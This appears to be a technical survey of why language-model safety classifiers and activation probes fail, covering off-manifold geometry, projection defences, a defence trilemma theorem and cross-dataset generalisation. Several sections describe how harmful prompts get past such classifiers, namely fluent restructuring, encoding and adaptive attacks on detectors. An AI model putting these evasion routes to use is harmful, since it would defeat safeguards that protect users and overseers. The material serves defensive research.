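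Suppose the penalty works and shrinks the third weight in the earlier example from $-0.8$ to 0. The head then gives every input the same score as the nearest point in the plane. The vector $(1, 0, 5)$ now scores 3, like the harmful text it came from, but so does $(1, 0, 5000)$. The vector $(-1, 0, 5000)$ scores $-3$, which gives a probability of harm of 0.05, although no training example lies near it.

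That rule works well when the displacement carries no meaning, as might be the case with a few typing errors, but poorly when it reflects content that the training texts lacked. A harmful request in an unfamiliar language might differ from acceptable English requests mainly in the third coordinate, and a head that gives that coordinate no weight would accept the request with high confidence.

A linear head cannot detect that an input is strange, whatever its weights. To do so, its score would have to rise as $x_3$ moved away from 0 in either direction, but a weighted sum that rises in one direction falls in the other. Detecting strange inputs requires a different kind of function, such as distance from the training data.

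### High confidence far from the data

A linear head can also become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. If the vector $(1, 0, 5)$ from the original example becomes ten times longer, its score changes from $-1$ to $-10$, and the predicted probability of harm falls from 0.27 to 0.00005.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for ReLU networks of any depth. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region its class scores are weighted sums of the inputs plus constants. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line until it enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest class score and the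 others grows linearly with $\alpha$, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network is very unlikely to break this condition. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards by dividing the scores by a constant only delays the same limit.

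Other kinds of function avoid this problem. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Far from every training example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the classes receive nearly equal probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, $\gamma = 1$, and the differences between their coefficients add up to 10 in absolute value. For any input more than 2.5 from every training example, Hein and colleagues' formula gives each class a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. A service could send such inputs for review.

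Hein and colleagues also tested ordinary image classifiers that they had trained with a weight penalty. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence in some class. The median factor needed ranged from 1.5 for a classifier trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

Salvatore and Ganguli (2026) found that the set of images an image classifier confidently assigns to one class, such as cats, can have about 3,000 dimensions. They estimate that natural images of a class have only about 20. Even in the most robust networks they examined, the set had far more dimensions than the human concept, so nearly all directions away from real cat pictures can lead to other images that the network confidently classifies as cats.

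### What layer normalisation changes

Hein and colleagues' limit does not carry over directly to a transformer, because transformers contain layer normalisation. This step subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides the results by the entries' standard deviation, and then applies learned scaling factors and offsets. Multiplying the incoming vector by 10 multiplies both the differences from the average and the standard deviation by 10, so the output is practically the same all along the theorem's straight line.

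Hein and colleagues note that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded input space. Before the learned scaling, a normalised vector of 1,024 entries is at most 32 long, so a head whose weight vector has length 1 cannot give it a score above 32 plus the bias. Transformers also use attention, and many use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their outputs are not weighted sums within flat-sided regions.

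The cap on confidence has little practical use, however. A score of 32 corresponds to a probability that differs from 1 by about one part in 80 trillion, and a score of 7 already exceeds 0.999. Hein and colleagues also showed that classifiers can be overconfident on many inputs even when the input space is bounded. When they clipped their scaled-up noise images back to valid pixel values, the ordinary classifiers still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. Layer normalisation limits a vector's length, but the vector can still point in a direction that no training text produced. A probe on a middle layer may not have even this cap, because many transformers normalise a copy of the activations and pass the unnormalised ones on to the next layer.

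### Boundary tilting

Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 dimensions in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, account for 95% of the variation, and each of the others accounts for a little of the rest. Embeddings are probably similar. Feng and colleagues' 85,164 training conversations far outnumber the few thousand dimensions of a typical embedding, so small irregularities could give the data some spread in every direction.

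Training can correct a leftover weight in a direction where the embeddings barely vary, but it does so slowly because the speed of correction is roughly proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. If the standard deviation of the embeddings is 100 times smaller in one direction than in another, the correction takes about 10,000 times as many steps.

Training can also enlarge weights in nearly flat directions. Tanay and Griffin (2016) analysed this for linear classifiers in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They measured tilt from the boundary that lies halfway between the two class averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. Tilting the boundary towards a nearly flat direction brings it closer to both averages but changes few verdicts on the data. If each average is 1 unit from the midpoint, its distance from a boundary tilted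 by angle $\theta$ is $\cos\theta$.

In one of their examples, the data follow a bell curve in each of two directions, and the variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the verdicts, but it reduces the distance from a class average to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16. By this measure, the 1,000 leftover weights in the earlier example tilt the boundary by about 46 degrees.

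Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that maximise the gap between two classes, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The tilt rose from 4 degrees with the strongest weight penalty to 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty and rose as the penalty weakened further, while training error approached zero. In a separate test on artificial images, they replaced 5% of each class with pure noise. A classifier allowed no training errors separated even the noise images correctly, by tilting 87 degrees. With a suitable penalty, it made a few errors and tilted only 3 degrees. Mislabelled texts in a safety dataset could have a similar effect on a linear head.

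The classifiers trained on digits never tilted towards directions in which the data did not vary, because such directions cannot help separate the examples. Starting the weights at zero therefore removes leftover weights but does not prevent this kind of overfitting.

The mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin propose but do not prove that deep networks undergo a curved version of the same tilting, mainly because the changes that mislead them look noisy in the same way as those that mislead a heavily tilted linear classifier. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on this and conjectures that training on deliberately altered images removes the tilt.

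The penalty's effect also depends on the units of the data. When Tanay and Griffin divided each pixel by its standard deviation before training, the best-performing classifier tilted by about 86 degrees despite the penalty. If an embedding coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, this rescaling multiplies it by 100, so a weight of 0.1 on the rescaled coordinate equals a weight of 10 on the original. Developers who standardise activations before fitting a probe could therefore reintroduce the sensitivity that the penalty is meant to remove.

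### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a model of how deep networks place their decision boundaries. They placed red and blue points in a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet halfway up a cube and trained a network to separate the colours. The network's boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the red points and just above the blue ones, although vertical walls through the sheet would also have separated the colours.

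"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" proposes that training has two phases. The decision boundary first moves close to the data (clinging), then develops shallow bulges around the examples (dimpling). Steep gradients perpendicular to the data let a shallow bulge give an example a confident score. As a result, a short move off the data manifold can reverse the verdict.

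To test this on real images, they approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They computed small changes that reversed a classifier's verdict and divided the length of each change by the length of its on-manifold part. A higher ratio means the change is closer to perpendicular to the manifold. They also restricted the changes to the manifold and measured how much longer they had to be to reverse the verdict. The digits in the table come from MNIST, and ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs.

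| Images | Ratio expected for a random direction | Measured ratio | Length of on-manifold changes, relative to unrestricted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The last column is weaker evidence than it appears that networks are especially fragile off the manifold, because random directions are also nearly perpendicular to a manifold with few dimensions, and the misleading changes were more perpendicular than random ones only on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are also not independent evidence. If the score is roughly linear near an image and its gradient is, as measured, 5.5 times weaker along the manifold, an on-manifold change must be about 5.5 times longer to have the same effect.

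The measurements support sensitivity off the manifold, but they give little support to the idea that training specifically develops perpendicular gradients. If training started from random weights and added weight along the manifold, the ratios would fall below the random ones, as they do on MNIST and ImageNet.

Another objection is the rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, where Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that classifiers learn patterns that predict the label but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. They altered each training image until a classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that wrong class. A new network trained only on these images had good accuracy on ordinary test images.

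If leftover weights were the only cause, we would expect the opposite result. In the three-coordinate example, the altered harmful point $(1, 0, 5)$ would have the label "acceptable", and the altered acceptable point $(-1, 0, -5)$ would have the label "harmful". A new head starting from zero would learn negative weights on the first and third coordinates, so it would give the original harmful point $(1, 0, 0)$ a negative score and accept it. *Discussion and Author Responses*, which includes replies by Ilyas and colleagues to comments on their work, also argues that a classifier trained on meaningless alterations would not work on real images.

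Shamir and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation for the experiment, in which the second network's boundary first clings to the altered images and then bends back until it nearly matches the first network's boundary. This could happen with a curved boundary, but not with the linear head above. They do not claim to explain why the same alterations often mislead networks with different designs and random starts. Shared brittle patterns would explain that more easily than leftover weights, which differ from one random start to the next. Developers of a safety classifier could train the same head from several random starts and compare the errors. Errors that varied between heads would point to leftover weights, while errors common to all of them would point to something in the data or the encoder.

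Both geometric accounts also assume that misleading inputs lie off the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) calls this assumption questionable, because researchers had also found such inputs on the manifold of a simple artificial dataset.

### When the encoder changes too

The derivation for the linear head assumes fixed embeddings, which is true of a probe or a classifier on a frozen sentence encoder. Fine-tuning a guard model changes the embeddings too. Each training step still changes the head's weights only by multiples of the current embeddings, but a direction the embeddings don't use at the first step may come into use later.

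The head's leftover weights can cause this. The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding is $(p - y)\,w$, so training pushes the embeddings of harmful texts along $w$ and those of acceptable texts against it. For the harmful text at $(1, 0, 0)$ with the weights $(3, 0, -0.8)$, the push is proportional to $(0.14, 0, -0.04)$. If the encoder can produce that movement, the third coordinate becomes nonzero and training starts to update the third weight, so that weight's random initial value affects how the model represents harm in its training texts.

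Fine-tuning may therefore leave the head with few unused directions, but the same argument applies to the encoder's weights. When a layer multiplies an incoming vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, the gradient for $W$ is built from the vectors $h$ that the training texts produce. If $v$ is perpendicular to all of those vectors, plain gradient descent leaves $Wv$ unchanged. Each text supplies a vector for every token, so probably few directions are completely unused, but many may be nearly unused.

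Melamed and colleagues' theorem does not settle this case. It assumes fixed inputs in a flat subspace and random starting weights, and they leave curved manifolds and deeper networks as open problems. A guard model's new head usually starts from random numbers or zeros, but its encoder starts from weights already pretrained on a vast amount of text. In directions barely represented in the safety examples, the model mostly keeps its pretrained response. That response may help it understand a Swahili sentence, but the model has not learned from the safety labels which Swahili sentences are harmful.

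## Whether misclassified inputs really leave the region of natural text

Leftover and tilted weights cause classification errors when an input's embedding moves in directions in which the training texts barely vary. The most direct test so far of whether real misclassified texts move this way used classifiers of news topics and reviews, not safety classifiers.

### Learning the region and projecting onto it

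Nguyen and Luu tested this with Textual Manifold-based Defense, a system they built in 2022 to protect text classifiers. The system learns the region of natural embeddings from examples. It then replaces each new embedding with a nearby point in that region and passes the replacement to the classifier.

They learned the region with a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into vectors, and the discriminator learns to tell these vectors from the embeddings of real texts. The generator learns to produce vectors that the discriminator labels as real. It also takes a category number so that it can cover separate clusters. A third network learns to recover this number from the generated vector, which pushes the generator to use a different part of the space for each category. Training also adjusts how often each category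 occurs, so unnecessary categories drop out.

To project a new embedding $t$, the third network first assigns it a category $c$. The system then draws $k$ sets of random numbers, generates a vector from each, and keeps the vector closest to $t$:

$$\hat{t} = G(z^*, c), \qquad z^* = \underset{z \in \{z_1, \dots, z_k\}}{\arg\min}\; \lVert G(z, c) - t \rVert$$

The classifier receives $\hat{t}$ instead of $t$. In the earlier example with three coordinates, a perfect projection would move $(1, 0, 5)$ to $(1, 0, 0)$. The head would then score it 3, whatever the third weight's starting value.

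### The distance test

The distance between $t$ and $\hat{t}$ also shows how far an embedding lies from the learned region. Nguyen and Luu compared this distance for three versions of film reviews that were not in the generator's training data: the original, one with random words replaced by synonyms, and one with word replacements that made the classifier misclassify the review. The two altered versions had the same share of words replaced on average.

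In all three language models tested (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), the misleading reviews lay clearly further from the learned region than the originals. Random synonyms left the distances almost unchanged, which is good evidence that misleading replacements shift the embedding in a way that replacing words alone does not.

The test is weaker evidence that the embeddings leave the region of natural text. The generator was trained only on embeddings of texts from the same dataset, so the region it learned is closer to the training region than to the whole natural-text manifold. A weather forecast would probably also lie far from a region learned from film reviews. The test therefore cannot distinguish off-manifold inputs from unfamiliar natural ones.

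The distance could also be a by-product of the misclassification itself. Fine-tuning tends to pull the embeddings of positive and negative reviews into separate clusters, so a review whose embedding has just crossed the boundary may lie in the sparse space between them, whatever caused the error. Unaltered reviews that the classifier also mislabels would be a useful control. If they lay equally far from the learned region, the distance would reflect the error rather than the alteration.

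### How much accuracy projection recovers

Nguyen and Luu also measured whether projection corrects the classifier's verdicts. They applied three automated word-replacement methods to 1,000 test texts from each of three datasets: news articles on four topics, film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. The methods could change at most 30% of the words in a news article and 10% in a review. The table gives the percentage of altered texts that the classifier got right, averaged over the three methods, first without projection and then with it.

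| Language model | News topics | Film reviews | Business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35 → 58 | 3 → 39 | 9 → 35 |
| RoBERTa | 41 → 60 | 2 → 60 | 22 → 64 |
| XLNet | 33 → 59 | 4 → 28 | 16 → 59 |

Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed between 92% and 97%, and projection never lowered it by more than 0.23 percentage points. Projection improved accuracy on altered texts greatly, but even in the best case the classifier got 36% of them wrong. Nguyen and Luu attribute the greater fragility on reviews to their length. Film reviews average 314 words and news articles 53, so a review allows many more combinations of replacements.

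Defences that ignore the manifold recovered similar accuracy in some cases, so these gains do not show that the manifold is responsible. One such defence classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and combines the predictions. With RoBERTa on business reviews, it reached 61% accuracy, compared with 64% for projection. Another, which trains on mixtures of synonyms, reached 34% with XLNet on film reviews, compared with 28% for projection.

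Nguyen and Luu also swapped their generator for one that had no categories and could therefore learn only a connected region, not separate clusters. Its projections lay 11% to 51% further from the original embeddings on average. Under one of the replacement methods, accuracy on film reviews fell from 34% to 4% with BERT, from 52% to 3% with RoBERTa, and from 19% to 4% with XLNet. These results fit a natural-text region with gaps between clusters, but the categories may have helped for another reason. If some categories contain mostly positive reviews and others mostly negative ones, the network that assigns the category acts as a second classifier, which may account for much of the benefit.

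### The limits of projection

A closer projection can lower accuracy. When Nguyen and Luu increased the number of candidates $k$ beyond an optimum, accuracy on altered texts fell slightly. They suspect that the generator can produce vectors outside the true region when it is given very improbable random numbers. A generator that could reproduce every vector would also reproduce the misleading one, so the classifier would make the same mistake.

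Projection also maps every input to a familiar embedding, even when the input really is unlike the training texts. It might give a harmful request in a language missing from those texts the same embedding as a harmless English question. A weight penalty has the same weakness.

A recent theorem seems to set a more basic limit. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a function $D$ that rewrites each prompt before it reaches a language model. Write $f(x)$ for the harmfulness of the model's response to prompt $x$, and call the prompt safe if $f(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

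- It is continuous, so small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to the rewritten prompt.
- It preserves utility, which means that $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, which means that $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that $f$ is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, or all in one piece. In a connected space, the safe region must have an edge point $z$ that safe prompts approach but that is not safe. The wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave $z$ unchanged. Since $f$ is continuous, $f(z) = \tau$. The wrapper is therefore not complete, because it leaves a prompt that is not safe unchanged.

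Bhatt and colleagues illustrate why continuity matters with prompts that are numbers from 0 to 1, $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. If a continuous wrapper preserves 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on, it must also preserve 0.5. A wrapper that maps every number at or above 0.5 to 0 and preserves the rest is complete and preserves utility, but it is discontinuous at 0.5.

This theorem guarantees only a mild failure, because $z$ just reaches the threshold. A stronger version guarantees a region of clearly unsafe prompts, but only if harmfulness rises steeply at $z$ compared with how much the wrapper can reduce it. To test this version, Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a two-dimensional map of prompt styles, where 66 of the 82 cells they filled were unsafe. For one smooth wrapper, the theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did. But this wrapper was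 a weak defence because it moved prompts almost parallel to the lines of equal harmfulness, and 68 cells were unsafe after it was applied. Wrappers that could move prompts in jumps of up to eight cells left none unsafe, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they are discontinuous.

### Whether text meets the theorem's assumptions

Strings of text are separate points with nothing between them, so a finite set of strings is not connected. Every function on such a set is continuous, so the continuity condition rules nothing out. Bhatt and colleagues show in an appendix that the theorem fails in a space of two separate points, one safe and one unsafe, because the wrapper can map both to the safe point.

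One reply is that a continuous function on a connected space can be drawn through any finite set of measured scores, and the theorem applies to that function. However, the edge point $z$ may be a vector that no string produces, in which case nobody can send it.

Their second reply is a separate result for finite sets. A wrapper that preserves utility and is complete must map at least two prompts to the same output, because it sends some unsafe prompt $u$ to a safe prompt $v$ and leaves $v$ unchanged. This is true of text but barely restricts a defence. A service that replaces every harmful request with one stock message maps many prompts to the same output on purpose. Bhatt and colleagues point out that any logging of attacks therefore has to happen before the replacement.

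A wrapper that works on embeddings could meet the theorem's connectedness condition, because the full space of vectors is connected. Nguyen and Luu's projection would still fall outside the theorem because it is discontinuous, since a tiny change to an embedding can change its category and send it to a different cluster. Blocking everything above a threshold is also discontinuous. Bhatt and colleagues count input classifiers as wrappers in their introduction, but their statement of scope excludes discrete classifiers and systems that reject inputs. The theorem therefore does not rule out a good projection or a good safety classifier. It also does not address the harder problem for both, which is recognising harmful inputs.

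### Errors inside the region

Classifiers also make mistakes on inputs that stay on the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele studied both kinds of error in image classifiers. One of their datasets consists of letters in 1,000 fonts that a program shifts, scales, shears and rotates, so they knew the manifold exactly. When they altered images freely to mislead the classifier, the point on the manifold nearest to the altered image was almost always the original image, so the alterations had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

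Like the dimpled manifold measurements, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random alteration would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. If six of the images' 784 dimensions ran along the manifold, the perpendicular part of a random alteration would typically be 99.6% as long as the whole alteration.

Stutz and colleagues then restricted the alterations to the manifold and required that the true label stay the same. They still found misclassified images, although these were much harder to find. The alterations made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues regard these errors as ordinary generalisation errors, like those a classifier makes on a held-out test set. More training images reduce such errors, but in their experiments did not affect robustness to unrestricted alterations. If the same is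 true of text, the two kinds of error need different remedies.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) relates a classifier's error rate to the average distance from a point to the nearest error, for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. For a given error rate, this distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap on the sphere, which sets an upper limit for any classifier. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,024 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the limit at about 0.07, while two random points are typically 1.4 apart. Most correctly classified points therefore have an error nearby that is also on the data manifold.

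The effect depends on the intrinsic dimension. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, the same 1% error rate allows an average distance of about 0.5 to the nearest misclassified point. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of text embeddings are mostly in the tens, so this result alone doesn't imply that every ordinary text has a misclassified neighbour.

Some texts do have misclassified neighbours. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for them using a generator trained on 570,000 pairs of human-written sentences, so that its output would stay close to natural language. They tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling," one classifier correctly judged that "The man is walking his dog" contradicts it, but judged that the equally ordinary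 sentence "The person is walking a dog" follows from it.

### Fragile features

The brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe can cause errors both inside and outside the region of natural text. An input that lacks such a pattern, or contains it by coincidence, is misclassified even if it is natural.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) sorts these patterns partly by how they relate to the features that people use. Some are small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with meaningful ones, and others are artefacts of the dataset with no such connection. A safety classifier could learn both sorts. The word "kill" appears in many harmful requests, which could explain the false positives on "kill the lights". If the harmful examples all came from a website where nobody uses capital letters, lower-case text would also predict harm in the training data,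 although the two are unrelated.

The fragile-feature account and the off-manifold account can both be true of the same classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates misleading inputs that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of trained weights. Leftover weights would cause bugs of this kind. The dimpled manifold model also describes bugs rather than fragile features, since it attributes errors to the shape of the boundary off the manifold.

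### Token noise and fluent rewording

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tests a safety classifier on both strange and fluent inputs. The researchers combined a frozen sentence encoder with several small classifiers and chose the best one for their main tests. It flags a prompt if the predicted probability of harm is at least 0.25. They tested it on three kinds of evasive harmful prompt that were missing from its training data.

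| Kind of harmful prompt | Prompts | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With added token noise | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.79 |
| Encoded, then decoded by the system | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.63 |
| Fluently restructured | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0.05 |

The strangest-looking prompts were easy to catch, but the classifier missed every fluent one at its default threshold. This is the opposite of what we would expect if strangeness were the main cause of errors. Ahmed and colleagues think the harmful request dominates the embedding when the rest of the prompt is noise, whereas harmless-looking framing weakens the harmful signal.

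However, the noise result is not a strong test of the off-manifold account. Ahmed and colleagues used a kind of noise designed to affect the language model behind the classifier, so any effect on the classifier itself would be accidental. As the earlier calculation showed, a random displacement usually changes a linear head's score very little. The chosen classifier is also a sum of decision trees, which compare individual coordinates with fixed cut-off values. Once a coordinate has passed its last cut-off, moving it further does not change the score, so the score cannot keep growing with distance as a linear head's does. Ahmed and colleagues also did not test evaders who know the encoder or the classifier.

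Strange strings can also evade the classifier, as encoded prompts show. Without the decoding step, it caught only 7% of them and gave them an average probability of 0.09. The classifier therefore caught all the strange strings in one case but rarely caught them in the other.

Ahmed and colleagues report inconsistent probabilities for the restructured prompts. They state that most lie between 0.019 and 0.023, but a threshold of 0.03 would miss prompts in that range, and their threshold test shows 100% caught at 0.03. The test also shows 75% caught at 0.04, 33% at 0.06 and none from 0.07 upwards. These results fit the average of 0.05, so the stated range is probably the mistake. The inconsistency doesn't affect the finding that the default threshold caught none of the prompts.

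There is more reason to doubt the proposed remedy of lowering the threshold to 0.03 for suspicious prompts. Ahmed and colleagues report that this flags none of 2,000 acceptable test prompts, because the highest probability among them is 0.027. Yet they also report a precision of 95.2% at the default threshold of 0.25, which means that 4.8% of the flagged prompts were acceptable and implies about 120 such prompts in their test set. The 0.027 maximum and the 95.2% precision cannot both be right for the same prompts, so the lower threshold may cause many more false positives than they report.

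The classifier may miss harmful prompts because it relies on a fragile feature, the style of the prompt. All the harmful training prompts came from one collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, and all the acceptable ones came from a collection of ordinary instructions, so the classifier could separate them partly by style. A harmful request written as a well-formed instruction would then look acceptable, even though its embedding lay well within the region of natural text. Nobody has tested this explanation on Reflex-Guard, but training it on harmful and acceptable prompts from the same source would be an easy test.

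### Where harmful prompts lie inside a language model

Probes and similar detectors depend on where harmful prompts lie among a language model's activations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that simple, hand-written evasive prompts are easy to separate from acceptable ones, even by distance alone. They also tested four detectors, three based on activations and one on gradients, against adaptive attackers with full knowledge of each detector. With thresholds set to flag about 5% of acceptable prompts, the detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the evasive prompts on the language model Llama 2 and none on another model, Vicuna.

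Zhang and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that harmful and acceptable prompts become effectively inseparable at any single layer. A detector fails when a harmful prompt falls on the acceptable side of its boundary, but that side contains far more than the embeddings of acceptable prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that one detector's boundary leaves a lot of freedom in a high-dimensional space. A misclassified embedding could therefore be far from all natural text, as the off-manifold account would predict, and a detector that measured distance from acceptable prompts might still separate it.

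Their detector supports this reading to some extent. At every layer, it ranks a set of reference prompts by distance from the new prompt and records the rank of the nearest acceptable ones. It caught 76% of adaptive attacks against it on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, at similar false positive rates. For one family of evasive prompts, the nearest neighbours were mostly harmful requests in the middle layers and acceptable ones in the later layers. Whether a prompt looks ordinary therefore depends on the layer examined.

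Zhang and colleagues also argue that there is overlap in the other direction, with acceptable prompts that contain sensitive words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods, falling among harmful ones. Their measurements support this for only some detectors. When such prompts replaced ordinary acceptable ones, the false positive rate of one detector that reads activations rose from 5% to 32%, while the rates of the other two went from 5% to 6% and from 4% to 3%. The overlap may therefore depend more on the layer and the detector's training than on the prompts.

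*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots activations from Llama 3.1 8B for seven families of evasive harmful prompts and four sets of acceptable ones. The families lay in different places, and some partly overlapped with acceptable prompts. The plots show only the three directions in which the data vary most, and Dang and colleagues warn that the plots do not establish whether all the families share one direction in the full space.

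The scatter is real for the plotted prompts, because points that are apart in the three-dimensional plots must also be apart in the full space. The overlap may not be real, because points that overlap in three dimensions may be far apart in the remaining thousands, just as two aeroplanes at different heights can have overlapping shadows. The plots also leave out the directions with little variation, where a small departure from the natural-text manifold would be most likely to appear.

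The scatter is a problem for any classifier trained on only some of the families. A boundary that separates two families from acceptable text may not separate a third that lies elsewhere in embedding space, even if all three consist of fluent writing.

### Which failures the account explains

The off-manifold account best explains inputs crafted to fool a particular classifier. Nguyen and Luu's misleading reviews and the prompts that got past Zhang and colleagues' detectors both fit this account, although in both cases the embeddings may have stayed within the region of natural text. The account also explains why random changes of the same size as the crafted ones have so little effect.

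The idea that misclassified inputs leave the region of natural text explains much less about errors on fluent harmful requests absent from the classifier's training data, or on harmless questions with alarming words, because both are natural text. Generalisation errors and fragile features are more likely causes, and projecting the embeddings of such inputs onto the natural-text manifold would barely move them.

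To tell these cases apart for a given error, it would help to measure how far the input is from a broad sample of ordinary text and from the classifier's own training texts. If both distances are large, that would suggest an off-manifold input. If only the distance to the training texts is large, that would suggest natural but unfamiliar text. If both are small, the classifier has misclassified text similar to its training data.

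## Failures on ordinary text the classifier was not trained on

A safety classifier can misjudge a routine business email or a plainly worded harmful request if its training data contained nothing similar. Developers often miss these errors because they usually take test examples from the same sources as the training examples.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much such tests overstate performance. The study combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, attempts to get past a chatbot's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI system processes. The harmless ones include company emails and ordinary instructions for chatbots. Fomin trained probes on the activations of four language models, mostly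 using logistic regression.

Standard five-fold cross-validation splits the combined data into five random parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test set. For most test prompts, the training data therefore includes many similar prompts from the same dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation instead trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one. Fomin did this for 17 datasets, after merging two that share a task.

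For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets left out. For the other three language models, it fell by about 0.08 to 0.17. Part of the drop may come from how Fomin computed AUROC. Eleven of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so AUROC can't be computed for each dataset separately, and Fomin pooled the scores from all the test sets. With whole datasets left out, those scores come from 17 probes trained on different data. If one probe scores every text higher than another does, its harmless texts can outrank the other's harmful ones, even if both probes separate their own texts well.

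Accuracy at a fixed threshold avoids this problem. Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without training examples from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy with related training examples | Accuracy without them | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
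| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails, which are ordinary business correspondence, when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not. The rate probably rose because most of the remaining emails in the training data contained prompt injections, so looking like an email predicted harm. When Fomin left Dolly, a collection of chatbot instructions, out of the training data, the probe flagged 0.4% of it. The training data still included other collections of harmless instructions, some of which contained exact copies of Dolly prompts.

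Results on plain harmful requests were also mixed. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, two collections of such requests, when Fomin left each out of the training data in turn. When Fomin left out both at once, the share caught across the two fell from 71% to 45%, which suggests that training on each had helped the probe recognise the other.

The errors also depend on the language model. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of one collection of prompt injections they were not trained on, while probes on the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none. A developer therefore cannot assume that a classifier will handle a kind of text well just because another one did.

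### Probes trained on two datasets

Performance can fall much further when the training data come from only two sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate Alpaca's harmless instructions from harmful prompts in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested each probe on held-out examples from its two training datasets, then on three new datasets: Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives results for two of their seven language models.

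| Language model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on held-out examples | Dolly accepted | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

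Across all seven models, the probes caught at most 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench. In three of the models, probes on the first or middle layer caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench, so choosing another layer would not have solved the problem.

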